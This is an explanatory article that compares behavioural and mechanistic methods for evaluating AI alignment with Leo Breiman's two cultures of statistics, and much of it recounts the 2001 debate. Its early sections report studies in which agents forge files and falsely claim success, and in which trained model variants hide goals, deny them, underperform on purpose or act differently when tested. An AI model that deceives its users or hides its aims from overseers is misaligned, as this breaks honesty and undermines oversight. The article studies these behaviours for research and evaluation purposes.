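# Behavioral Evaluation and Mechanistic Understanding in AI Alignment, Compared with the Two Cultures of Statistics

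## What are behavioral evaluation and mechanistic study?

Behavioral evaluation and mechanistic study are two ways of finding out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system will do. Behavioral evaluation measures a system's outputs and actions on chosen inputs, without examining its internal computation. Mechanistic study explains those outputs in terms of the system's internal representations and computations. Both are used in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and alignment researchers disagree about how much to rely on each. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman described a similar disagreement in his field, between statisticians who modeled the process behind their data and those who judged any method by how well it predicted.

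*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a behavioral study of whether language models will deceive their users. It ran nine models as agents, meaning they could act through software tools, on everyday errands in simulated email, shopping and payment applications. Each of the 477 tasks included some source of pressure, such as a corrupted file or an order from someone in authority, but still allowed an honest response. In one task, the user wanted to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent reported that it couldn't read the file. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

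To catch such cases, the researchers had another language model compare each report with the log of what the agent had seen and done by that point. An honest report of failure did not count as deception. Where this judge reached a verdict, it marked reports as deceptive in 114 of 459 runs by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 7 of 405 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and none of 472 by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra's low rate is less reliable than it looks, because the judge reached no verdict on another 72 of its runs, about ten times the number it marked as deceptive.

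Some false statements cannot be checked against a log. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) studied eight variants of one open model, each trained further to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it when asked. Two variants could give the same denial of the same goal, true for one and false for the other, and someone with only the transcripts could not tell which was which. The study therefore used a probe, a classifier that detects a property from the numbers a model computes internally. On such a pair, the probe caught 94 percent of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the true ones.

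The probe's results varied more across all eight variants. On a scale where 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect separation, it scored above 90 on five of them and only 63 on a variant whose hidden goal was to underperform at mathematics. A simpler method did about as well, with a median score of 91.3 percent against the probe's 90.8. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each variant whether it had answered truthfully, then compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying an untruthful answer. This method requires only the probabilities of possible replies.

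A probe's alarm also doesn't show how the model produced the falsehood. To learn that, a researcher would have to trace the computation that leads to the denial, then change parts of it and see whether the denial changes too.

### Language models, training and alignment

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, each piece depending on the text so far. It contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, gives the standard account of training, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes a mistake, to improve its performance. Nobody writes the rules by which the finished network works. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations, the numbers the network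 computes between input and output, differ with every input.

Developers follow this with more training, for example on human ratings of the model's answers. This training also rewards or penalizes outputs without specifying the computation that produces them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Two models can give identical answers on a test while one relies on a general rule and the other on a shortcut that happens to work for the test questions.

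A model is aligned when it acts as its developers and users intend. Alignment differs from capability. An agent that cannot open a file and says so has shown a limit of its capability, whereas one that forges a replacement and reports success has shown a failure of alignment, though it may be more skilled. Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that researchers usually treat alignment as governing behavior across all possible interactions, while an evaluation observes a finite number of them.

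### The two approaches and what lies between them

Barez and colleagues state the difference formally by treating the model as a function *f* with weights θ, so that an input *x* gives the output *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*). Behavioral work studies pairs of *x* and *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) for inputs in a finite test set. Mechanistic work examines how the activations and the weights θ relate to behavior. The survey reserves the word "mechanistic" for analyses that also make causal claims, which researchers test by intervening, for instance by removing a component and seeing how the output changes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise require explanations to be causal and falsifiable. Researchers in the field call this work mechanistic interpretability. Its best-known tools include sparse autoencoders, which break activations down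 into recognizable features, and circuit analysis, which traces how parts of the network combine to produce an output.

Behavioral evaluation needs only black-box access, the ability to send a model inputs and see its outputs, while mechanistic study needs white-box access, which adds the weights and activations. However, for several of the most widely used methods, the kind of access doesn't match the aim.

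One of these is reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before an answer or action. Models write it mainly because it improves their performance, as *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) explains, and another model's ability to monitor it is a by-product. The text is an output, so this counts as black-box work, yet the monitor reads it for evidence of what went on inside. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions that affect how good this evidence is. The model has to write its reasoning out and to need it for complex problems. The text must be in readable language and match the computation that the model performs. The monitor must recognize harmful behavior when the text reveals it, and reading the text must add something to watching the actions alone. The first condition already holds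 less well than it did. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and a much larger set of tasks that the model can do without any written reasoning.

Probes look further inside a model, but a probe alone shows only that some information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. A probe may also detect something other than what it is labeled as detecting. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes earlier deception probes that often flagged fiction and role-play. Sometimes the activations come from a different model than the one being tested. Zhang and colleagues had no internal data from the Gemini models they tested, so they replayed the transcripts through a smaller open model and probed that. Their probe separated false reports from honest ones well, but it measured the state of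 the smaller model as it processed the transcripts.

Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations to change what the model does. Because it is an intervention, it can support a causal claim, for example that a certain direction makes false statements more likely. Researchers can also use it only to control the model, without explaining how the model computes that direction or what else depends on it. Whether a method counts as mechanistic study therefore depends on how researchers use it. By the criteria of Barez and colleagues, a probe becomes part of a mechanistic argument if researchers go on to test its direction by steering, but not if they use it only to raise alerts.

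### The correspondence with statistics

In the 1990s, Breiman noticed that statisticians and computer scientists analyzed data differently (Kass, 2021, *The Two Cultures*), and in a 2001 paper he urged statisticians to put more emphasis on prediction. He pictured nature as a box that turns inputs *x* into responses *y*. An analyst may want to predict the responses to future inputs or to extract information about how nature connects inputs to responses (Pietraho, *Two Cultures*). Analysts in Breiman's data-modeling culture assume a model of how the data arose and estimate its parameters. Those in his algorithmic-modeling culture treat the inside of the box as unknown, look for any algorithm that predicts well, and check it on cases not used to fit it.

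The parallel with alignment rests on three matches.

| In statistics | In alignment |
|---|---|
| Nature's unknown process, which turns inputs into responses | The trained model, which turns inputs into outputs |
| A fitted data model of that process | A mechanistic explanation of the model's behavior |
| Prediction of new cases | Prediction of the model's behavior in new conditions |

Each match is imperfect. Nature's process is hidden, while a developer can read and change every weight of a trained model and rerun it on the same input. A data model and a mechanistic explanation are both simplified accounts that can fit well or badly, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a measure of how well an explanation fits a model. But a statistician usually checks a data model only against data, whereas an interpretability researcher can also check an explanation against the network's parts. It is also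 odd for the trained model to take the place of nature, because it is itself a product of the algorithmic approach, a predictor whose makers did not model how text arises.

The third match needs the most care because an algorithm in Breiman's sense gives a prediction for each new case, while a behavioral test usually gives a rate, which describes a sample of the model's behavior. The rate becomes a prediction only when someone adds an assumption about future use. For example, Claude Opus 5 gave no misleading reports in 472 runs, which would put its true rate below about 0.6 percent with 95 percent confidence if the runs were independent draws from the work that users will give the model. They are not, because the 477 tasks are variants of 257 originals, all in simulated applications, with pressures that the researchers devised.

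How often a model deceives depends on the test conditions as well as the model itself, and even small changes in conditions can matter. Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived after receiving an authority notice at the start, and delivered the notice two turns later instead. Misleading reports fell from 24 of 24 to 12 of 23, though some of that drop must come from selection, because the researchers chose tasks in which the model had already deceived. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. A model may also recognize a test and act differently in it.

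Measurements of a model's internals also require an assumption about future use. One of the variants that Hollinsworth and colleagues studied steered customers toward a fictional cloud provider only when its instructions marked the customer as a business, and it denied doing so. With business customers, the probe caught 94 percent of the false denials. With free-tier customers, the model gave the same denials, but the probe flagged only 2 percent of them. The researchers suggest that the hidden goal may not be active with free-tier customers. If so, the probe was right about those conversations, but its results there gave no warning of how the model would treat business customers.

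### Earlier arguments over explanation and testing

The question of whether people need to understand a black box or only test it predates the current work on language models. Shen (2022) argued in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run the model at will is both necessary and sufficient. Shen defined trust in a model as the expectation that it will fulfill a contract, meaning a specified behavior on a specified kind of data, so evaluating trust means predicting behavior. Looking inside is unnecessary because someone who can run the model on any input can collect evidence about any behavior. Doctors, for example, rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Looking inside is also not enough, because beyond a certain complexity even programmers with the full source code have to run a program to find out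 what it does.

Being able to run a model on any input is different from having run it on the inputs that will matter, as Shen acknowledges. An evaluator who has samples of future use can estimate performance directly. Otherwise, the evaluator has to infer it from substitute data, and Shen allows that knowledge of internals can help with this, particularly where data are scarce or nobody has specified the contract. The sufficiency claim holds in principle, but Shen concedes that fulfilling it in practice may take enormous effort. *The limited upside of interpretability* similarly argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex, advanced AI agent is generally to run it in the exact environment in question. Testers may not have access to that environment before the system is in use.

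An argument on the other side is that evaluators must look inside a system because it might be deceptive. A sufficiently capable deceptive system could say whatever its evaluators want to hear, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* rejects this argument, which its author once accepted. The essay grants that relying on behavior alone is deeply flawed, but objects that the argument applies a standard of rigor to behavioral methods that it does not apply to interpretability.

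In *The AI/ML Wars*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2022) connected Breiman's paper with a dispute about explainable AI, which builds a second, simpler model to account for a black box's decisions. Mayo observed that the demand for understanding had returned even where algorithmic methods had largely won. Babic and colleagues, writing in *Science*, called such explanations "fool's gold" because they may not give the actual reasons for a prediction, and wanted well-designed clinical trials for riskier medical systems. Cynthia Rudin, another critic of explainable AI, instead wanted high-stakes decisions to rest on models simple enough to understand from the start. Mayo took no side and asked for severe tests of both black boxes and explanations. For example, a check that could not have found bias does not support a claim that a model is unbiased. The "fool's gold" criticism does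 not apply unchanged to mechanistic study, because mechanistic researchers examine the original network instead of building a second model. Their account of that network can still be wrong, however, so it also needs severe testing.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, cites Breiman's 2001 paper for the view that opaque systems are far more powerful than neat formulas. It argues that nobody should expect to compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and that compression would lose the rare cases where the danger often lies. It still recommends using white-box access to find and alter patterns of activity across many neurons. This approach includes the kind of steering that Barez and colleagues count among the tools of mechanistic interpretability.

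## What did Leo Breiman argue in 2001, and how was he answered?

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) argued that statisticians' commitment to data models had led to irrelevant theory and questionable scientific conclusions, and had kept them away from some of the most interesting new problems. He also thought that opaque algorithms often outperformed neat formulas. His criticism grew out of his work outside universities. He had resigned after seven years as an academic probabilist and spent thirteen years as a freelance consultant before joining the statistics department at Berkeley in 1980. *Statistical Science* published the paper with comments by four statisticians and a rejoinder.

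Both of Breiman's cultures seek to predict outcomes and to learn about nature, but they check their models differently. Data modelers use yes-or-no tests of whether a model, such as a linear regression, fits the data, while algorithmic modelers measure how accurately a fitted function predicts new cases. Breiman estimated that 98 percent of statisticians were data modelers and 2 percent were algorithmic modelers, as were many researchers in other fields. He did not explain how he got these figures. Bradley Efron of Stanford, one of the four commentators, replied that the "prediction culture" was a lot bigger than 2 percent, at least around Stanford.

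### The consulting work behind the argument

In the mid-1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency funded a project to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead, because existing alerts went out only on the morning of the day they covered. The analysts had seven years of readings on more than 450 weather variables. They fitted large linear regressions to the first five years, pruned the variables, added squared terms and interactions, and pruned again. They then tested the final equation on the last two years, which they had set aside. It raised too many false alarms, and Breiman called the project a failure.

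The EPA also needed to know which of the thousands of compounds it sampled each year might be toxic. A mass spectrum, which records the fragments a molecule breaks into, was quick and cheap to measure, but only a trained chemist could work out the compound's structure from it. Many toxic compounds contain halogens such as chlorine, so the agency asked whether a program could detect chlorine from the spectrum alone. Breiman had 30,000 compounds of known structure and used 25,000 for fitting and 5,000 for testing. Standard statistical classifiers were hard to adapt because the number of measurements varied between compounds, so he used a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Built from 1,500 candidate questions, the tree was 95 percent accurate both on compounds with chlorine and on those without.

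Neither project cleanly compared the two cultures. Nobody ran a modern algorithm on the ozone data, which Breiman regretted, so the problem may simply have been too hard. The questions in the chlorine tree came from research into the marks that chlorine leaves in a spectrum, so the tree relied on chemistry as well as computation. But the work convinced Breiman that accuracy on a test set decides how good a model is. University statisticians had a different standard. When he described his decision trees to a friend from the Berkeley department, the friend first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

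### The case against data models

Linear regression, the most familiar data model, treats each response as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise:

*y* = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *b*<sub>M</sub>*x*<sub>M</sub> + ε

The analyst estimates the weights *b* from the data, then calculates how much chance alone could have changed each estimate. In both steps, the analyst assumes that the equation is correct. Breiman objected that the conclusions are about the model's mechanism, not nature's, and may be wrong if the model imitates nature poorly.

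One of Breiman's examples was a study of sex discrimination in a university's faculty salaries. A well-known statistician regressed salary on gender and on measures of academic performance, such as papers published and teaching record. The weight on gender was significant at the 5 percent level, meaning that a weight so large would turn up less than one time in twenty if gender made no difference and the equation were otherwise correct. People accepted the result as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman complained that the analysis had focused on the model instead of the problem. He asked whether the data could answer the question of discrimination at all, and whether a significance test made sense when the "sample" was the entire faculty.

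Breiman argued that the checks careful analysts used in 2001, goodness-of-fit tests and plots of the residuals (the gaps between fitted and actual values), fail when there are many variables. When he simulated data in seven dimensions with a controlled amount of nonlinearity, the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. Theoretical work by Bickel, Ritov and Stoker indicated that a test for every kind of misfit at once has little power to detect any particular kind. William Cleveland, one of the founders of residual analysis, had admitted at a Berkeley seminar in 1993 that the method could not uncover lack of fit in more than four or five dimensions. The tests also no longer apply if an analyst adds or drops variables after looking at the data. D. R. Cox of Oxford, the commentator who disagreed with Breiman most, accepted at least part of this, writing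 that unfocused tests of model adequacy "are rarely helpful."

Breiman proposed instead to give nature and the model the same input and measure how close their outputs are. The inputs have to be new, because a model with enough parameters can match the data used to fit it without capturing anything general. When data are scarce, the analyst can cross-validate by leaving out part of the data, predicting it from the rest, and repeating this with other parts. The result is a number rather than a pass or fail, so analysts can use it to rank models that have all passed the usual tests.

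### The Rashomon effect

The ranking may not produce a clear winner. Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect" for cases in which many different equations have about the same, lowest error rate. The name comes from the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to a death report the same facts but tell very different stories about what happened. For example, there are 142,506 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a regression (Breiman says about 140,000), and usually many of the resulting equations come within 1 percent of the lowest error. He wrote out three equations of the kind that might tie in this way. Together they use 14 different variables, and only one variable appears in more than one equation. A reader who wanted to know which variables matter would get a different answer from each.

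The same thing happens with algorithmic models. When Breiman removed a random 2 or 3 percent of the data and regrew a decision tree, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, starting from new random weights each time. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data.

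Breiman counted the effect against data models because data modelers draw their conclusions from the form of one fitted equation, and a rival equation that fits as well undermines those conclusions. An analyst who wants only predictions can use any of the good models or combine them. Breiman favored combining them, and cited a study by Arena and colleagues that predicted the toxicity of chemicals with four-variable logistic regressions. A combination of many such regressions was more stable than a single one and more accurate on a test set. But a combination of many equations does not give a simple picture of how the variables affect the response, and Breiman himself called such a picture the greatest advantage of data modeling.

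### Accuracy against simplicity

Decision trees are easy to read. Breiman once used one to analyze delays in Colorado's criminal courts and showed it to the state's judges. One branch separated out a district with longer delays. He didn't comment on it, but as he left he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

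Breiman's preferred method for prediction was the random forest, which he had helped to develop. It grows many trees, perhaps 100, on randomly altered versions of the data, and considers only a random selection of the variables at each split. Each tree votes on a new case, and the majority decides. Breiman found that the forest made fewer errors than a single tree on all ten datasets he tested. The error rate fell from 12.4 to 3.4 percent for recognizing printed letters, but only from 25.3 to 24.2 percent for diagnosing diabetes. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, since nobody can follow a vote among 100 trees. From such comparisons he concluded that the most accurate predictors are generally not simple, which he called the Occam dilemma.

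Breiman's evidence for the dilemma was narrower than his claim. He compared random forests with decision trees from his 1984 program, which chose each split in turn without searching for the best tree overall. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the Rashomon effect counts against the dilemma, because when noisy data allow many equally good models, some of them are likely to be simple. Finding them takes computing power that Breiman did not have.

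Breiman also attacked the habit of discarding variables before fitting a model. He preferred to add more, such as products of the original variables. Thirty variables become about 40,000 if all products of up to four of them are included. With so many dimensions, a flat boundary can often separate two classes completely, and a method called the support vector machine finds the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest cases on either side. Vladimir Vapnik had proved a limit on how badly such a boundary can do on new cases:

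expected error ≤ expected number of support vectors / (*N* − 1)

Here *N* is the number of training cases, and the support vectors are the cases closest to the boundary. The theorem assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, but it doesn't assume a particular data model. Cox was wary of it because statisticians already knew that complete separation is quite likely with many explanatory variables, and they regarded the resulting boundaries as unstable. He suspected that cross-validation could give "a quite misleading illusion of stability" in such cases, but he left experience to settle the question in each application.

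### The hepatitis example

Breiman reanalyzed the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, to show that an opaque model can supply information as well as predictions. Efron and Gong (1983) had counted 33 deaths in the same group. The records held 19 variables for each patient, including age, symptoms and blood tests. Predicting that every patient would live gives an error rate of 20.6 percent, so a useful model has to have a lower one.

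Breiman compared a random forest with a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the variables into a probability of death. For each method, he left out a random tenth of the patients, predicted their outcomes from the rest, and averaged the errors over 100 repetitions. Logistic regression was wrong 17.4 percent of the time and the forest 12.3 percent. In a group of 155 patients, logistic regression would make about 27 mistakes and the forest about 19, while predicting that every patient survives would make 32.

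He then asked which variables mattered. The usual method in logistic regression is to divide each variable's weight by the uncertainty in its estimate. Variables 7 and 11 scored highest. The dataset's public page, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Hepatitis* (1988), lists these as loss of appetite and "spiders," small clusters of blood vessels visible in the skin.

A forest has no such weights, so Breiman used a measure now known as permutation importance. Each tree grows from a bootstrap sample, which the program makes by drawing patients at random and putting each one back before the next draw. On average, a little over a third of the patients are never drawn, so they can serve as test cases for that tree. To measure albumin's importance, for example, the program shuffles only the albumin values among these left-out patients and runs them down the tree again. If the trees don't use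 albumin, the shuffling changes nothing. The importance of albumin is the percentage by which the shuffling increases the error rate across the forest.

By this measure, variables 12 and 17 stood out. They were ascites, which is fluid in the abdomen, and albumin, a protein the liver makes. Breiman checked both pairs of variables by fitting models to them alone.

| Method and variables | Error rate |
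|---|---|
| Predict survival for everyone | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression, all 19 variables | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression, appetite and spiders | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression, ascites | 15.7% |
| Logistic regression, albumin | 19.3% |
| Random forest, all 19 variables | 12.3% |
| Random forest, ascites | 14.3% |
| Random forest, albumin | 14.3% |

Together, the two variables that logistic regression had ranked highest did worse than predicting that every patient would survive. Ascites or albumin alone gave about three-quarters of the forest's improvement over that baseline, and using both did no better than using one. Breiman's conclusion that either one alone provided "virtually all" of the predictive capability is therefore somewhat too strong.

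The two methods named different variables because the two fitted models depended on different variables. When Breiman applied the shuffling method to the logistic regression, neither ascites nor albumin made the top three, so the difference did not come only from how he had measured importance. Little changed when he removed one of the two and fitted the logistic regression again, which he did because they are highly correlated and correlated variables can hide each other's influence in a regression. His explanation was that the logistic regression, which only modestly beat the baseline, had extracted little useful information from the data, so its weights were a poor guide.

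The trouble with the logistic regression probably came from estimating 19 weights from only 155 patients. In Breiman's own figures, a logistic regression on ascites alone had a lower error than one on all 19 variables, 15.7 percent against 17.4, so the logistic formula could make good use of ascites. The 15.7 percent may be slightly too low, because Breiman chose ascites after the forest had identified it as important in the same patients. Even so, the example is better evidence for checking a model's accuracy before interpreting it than for the superiority of algorithmic models over data models.

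Efron already knew these records well. In the 1970s or early 1980s, Peter Gregory of the Stanford medical school reduced the 19 variables to four: malaise, ascites, the level of bilirubin in the blood, and the physician's prognosis. Gail Gong then had a computer repeat the whole selection procedure on 500 bootstrap samples of the patients, and Diaconis and Efron (1983) reported the results. The chosen variables changed from sample to sample, and each of Gregory's four was selected in fewer than 60 percent of the samples. Diaconis and Efron concluded that the original selection could not "be taken very seriously."

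Breiman thought that Diaconis and Efron had missed the reason. Ascites and albumin can stand in for each other, so a procedure that picks one is unlikely to pick the other, and each appears less often than its value warrants. One or the other appeared in seven of the ten samples for which Diaconis and Efron listed the selected variables.

Efron replied that ascites or albumin had appeared in 60 percent of all 500 samples, while the physician's prognosis, a single variable, had appeared in 59 percent. (The public dataset labels this variable "histology," the study of tissue.) Since Efron and Gong had found ascites in 37 percent, albumin must have appeared without it in about 23 percent. Breiman was right that substitution had lowered the count for ascites, but counting the two together only brings them level with a variable that his forest had not singled out. The counts don't prove the forest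 wrong either, because how often a step-by-step procedure selects a variable doesn't measure how much a forest relies on it.

Efron asked in what sense any of these variables was "important," and Breiman conceded in his rejoinder that the term had no satisfactory theoretical definition. He pointed out that deleting one of two highly correlated variables and refitting the model barely reduces its accuracy, while both variables rank as important under his shuffling method. Ascites and albumin would therefore both be unimportant by one reasonable definition and important by another. He did not respond to Efron's comparison of 60 and 59 percent.

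The shuffling method turned out to be unreliable for correlated variables such as this pair. Shuffling one of them creates combinations of values that few or no real patients have, so the forest has to make predictions far from any data. Mentch and Hooker (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, report that this tends to inflate the importance scores of correlated variables, and they recommend against the method. Forests can also understate importance. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) describes a test on liver data in which a forest gave almost no importance to two correlated blood measurements that are medically informative.

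### Accuracy first, then information

Breiman advised analysts to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why." He rejected the idea that they must choose between accuracy and interpretability. "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information," he wrote, and a simple model is only one way to get it. He also said that data models were sometimes the most appropriate tool, and that the best solution to a problem might be an algorithm, a data model or a combination.

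He gave two more examples of information from a black box. In a study of 345 patients with liver trouble, a random forest's measure of similarity between cases divided the severely ill into two groups, one with high scores on three blood tests and the other with low scores. In a study of lymphoma, a forest ranked the importance of 4,682 genes from only 81 samples, without first discarding any genes. Breiman doubted that a data model could have uncovered similar information.

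Breiman uses all three examples to argue that models with higher predictive accuracy give more reliable information about the mechanism behind the data. This is hard to dispute when accuracy is low, since a model that predicts no better than guessing the same outcome for every case gives no good reason to believe what it implies about causes. But the claim that high accuracy makes this information reliable conflicts with the Rashomon effect, in which several models may predict equally well and still imply different mechanisms.

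Bruce Hoadley, a commentator from the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, raised this problem with what he jokingly called the "Ping-Pong theorem." If his company showed Breiman its best result on some data, Breiman could build a forest that beat it, then the company could see his result and build a scoring formula that beat the forest, and so on. Hoadley inferred that for any black box in which a certain variable is important, someone could build an equally accurate one without that variable. He based this on experience in such contests and did not prove it. But if he was right, permutation importance describes one fitted model and may reveal little about nature, the same objection Breiman had made to data models. Breiman's rejoinder addressed two of Hoadley's other points but did not address this one.

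### Prediction when conditions change

Cox's most serious objection was that future cases often don't resemble past ones, and a test set can't check predictions about such cases. He accepted, though "somewhat against the grain," that a black box may be best when the resemblance is close, as in short-term economic forecasting or flood warnings. One of his counterexamples was predicting how many people would fall ill in Britain's epidemic of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease linked to eating infected beef. In 2001, doctors had known of the disease for only a few years, so there was no past epidemic to train or test an algorithm on. His other example was predicting how cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10 percent would affect cancer rates in the United States. This question is about an intervention, and data collected without the intervention address it only indirectly.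 Cox argued that predictions like these become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

The objection challenges the assumption behind Breiman's method that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Breiman named this as the one assumption in the theory of algorithmic modeling. Cross-validation estimates how a model will do only on such cases, so a random forest could pass every cross-validation test and still fail after conditions change, with no sign of the problem in its test results.

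Breiman quoted the v-CJD passage in his rejoinder and wrote "I agree." When there are too few data for prediction but a government must still decide, he said, it is reasonable to build a model from whatever data exist, common sense and knowledge of the subject. He treated such cases as an exception, then complained that Cox wanted data models only. That was unfair to Cox, who had written that excluding work like Breiman's from statistics would be "impoverished and extremely unhistorical." Breiman thus conceded the point about changed conditions but did not say how it should alter his rule that a model should be judged by its accuracy on a test set.

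Hoadley made a similar objection from inside the algorithmic culture. A test sample is usually a random part of the present population, while a credit score has to work on future borrowers. Fair, Isaac therefore rebuilt some of its main products every 18 to 24 months and limited the influence of any single variable, in case its meaning changed. Breiman replied that a model must be refitted with data from the new conditions, though the method of building it may stay the same. This works for a lender, who has a steady supply of new borrowers and can find out within months who has paid. It would not have helped anyone forecast v-CJD, because the new data would have come only from the epidemic they were trying to forecast.

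### New methods and complicated methods

Efron agreed that new algorithms were good for statistics, but he distrusted the comparisons that made them look so successful. He offered two rules, the first being that new methods always look better than old ones. He said it is very hard to run an honest comparison and easy to cheat without meaning to, by choosing favorable examples or by putting more effort into the exciting new method than into the dull old one. The second rule was that complicated methods are harder to criticize than simple ones. By then statisticians could easily check the efficiency of a logistic regression, but finding the limits of a support vector machine was "no small matter."

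Breiman's hepatitis study can be criticized for unequal effort. He compared his own invention, the random forest, with a logistic regression on all 19 variables, although his later run on ascites alone shows that a smaller regression could do better. The forest still had a lower error rate than the smaller regression, 12.3 percent against 15.7, but its advantage was a third smaller than in the first comparison. Some of his other evidence doesn't have this weakness. A separate project had compared 18 classifiers, and the forest would have ranked first on all four of the datasets that came with their own test sets. He also reported that a neural network built specially for reading handwritten ZIP codes beat the forest, with an error of 5.1 percent against 6.2.

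In the rejoinder, Breiman answered that he was a pragmatist: "Prove that you've got a better mousetrap and I'll buy it." He had gone to his first machine-learning conference in 1992 deeply skeptical of neural networks, but talk after talk reporting better results on test sets changed his mind. Efron's point, however, was about how researchers produce such results, so more results of the same kind do not answer it. Breiman had a better answer to Efron's remark that the new algorithms have enormous numbers of "knobs to twiddle." He replied that a random forest has only one setting for the user to choose and works well over a wide range of values for that setting.

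Efron also thought that prediction alone was seldom enough. The post office needs only a program that reads addresses correctly, but Gregory had studied hepatitis partly to understand the disease. "The whole point of science is to open up black boxes," Efron wrote, and then to build better ones. Breiman answered that science moves from simple to complex theories. General relativity is harder to understand than Newton's laws, and physicists accept this and extract what information they can. The comparison does not quite work, because physicists know what each term in the equations of relativity stands for, and they wrote the equations to describe how nature works. In Breiman's own scheme, that makes relativity a model of the inside of the box. A random forest is complex in a different way, because its thousands of branches do not stand for parts of nature.

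### Accuracy that people can read

Hoadley agreed with most of the paper and thought that his company had been practicing algorithmic modeling since the 1960s. To predict whether a credit-card customer would fall seriously behind on payments, its engineers started with 24 numbers, the monthly bills and payments of the past year. They turned these into thousands of derived measures, such as how often a customer had been more than two months late, and kept about 100. They then divided the customers into about ten groups and built a separate scoring table for each. They judged the formula only by how well it worked on the test sample, and didn't test the weights for significance or claim that the formula was true.

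But these scores were also easy to read, because clients insisted on it and lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve a formula before the company could use it. Hoadley therefore disputed the Occam dilemma. He had used ordinary logistic regression to build what he called the Fat Scorecard, a model with 162 weights. Only one weight was statistically significant, so the model was useless by textbook standards, but on the test sample it slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built for the same data. It also beat a more conventional, thinner version on test samples from one, two and three years later.

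The Fat Scorecard is hard to place in either of Breiman's two cultures, because it was a data modeler's tool that Hoadley judged only by its predictions. Logistic regression belongs to the data-modeling culture only when the analyst treats its equation as a description of how the data arose. This is consistent with the hepatitis results, where logistic regression did badly with 19 variables and fairly well with one.

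Breiman replied that Fair, Isaac's success was an exception and that interpretability was "a secondary goal that can be finessed." He described a computer scientist who managed investments with large neural networks. This man explained the networks to clients by fitting simple decision trees to their inputs and outputs and showing the clients the trees, which kept them happy. The story doesn't answer Hoadley, whose clients could read the formula that actually set the score. The investors saw a second model that imitated the first, a kind of explanation that Babic and colleagues later called "fool's gold."

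Hoadley also warned that algorithmic modelers can fool themselves by adjusting their methods until the results look good. Sometimes they look at the test sample while doing so, which makes the measured error too low. He compared this with the tinkering that invalidates goodness-of-fit tests, which Breiman had criticized in data modelers. Breiman's reply did not mention this warning.

### Whether the two cultures were a caricature

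Cox called the paper's picture of mainstream statistics a caricature, though one with enough truth to be thought-provoking. Breiman had judged the field by its journals, where statisticians analyze data mostly to illustrate a technique. Cox said that real analyses appear in scientific journals or in reports to governments and businesses, usually with little statistical detail. A good analyst starts from a question, asks how the data came about and what biases or errors they contain, and uses formal models as guides. Breiman had also complained that medical researchers applied Cox's model of survival times by default. Cox noted that his original paper, "often quoted but probably rarely read," had compared several possible models. He also suspected that weak data and poor study design limited scientific conclusions more often than weak analysis did.

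Breiman replied that most people did not do the careful work Cox described. He suggested counting the licenses for standard statistical software, and guessed that routine users outnumbered analysts of Cox's kind by at least 100 to 1. Cox had already granted that nonstatisticians, and statisticians short of time, often worked this way. The two therefore disagreed less about the facts than about whether to judge a field by its best practice or its most common practice. Breiman also had some evidence against the best practice, from a diabetes study in a book Cox had written with Nanny Wermuth. The study had 68 patients and seven explanatory variables. Cox and Wermuth had checked their regressions with residual plots but had not estimated how well the regressions would predict outcomes for new patients.

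The last commentator, Emanuel Parzen of Texas A&M University, supported Breiman's call for reform but doubted that there were only two cultures. He wrote that statistics had many, and that at specialist workshops each group wonders why all other statisticians don't think the same way. He also renamed Breiman's two goals, calling prediction "management," which seeks useful answers in the short run, and information "science," which seeks understanding and control in the long run. He wanted analysts to test routinely whether their input variables depend on one another, to guard against mistakes like the one over ascites and albumin. Breiman did not want to fight over the number of cultures, but he preferred his own division because it rested on one clear question, whether the analyst is modeling the inside of the box.

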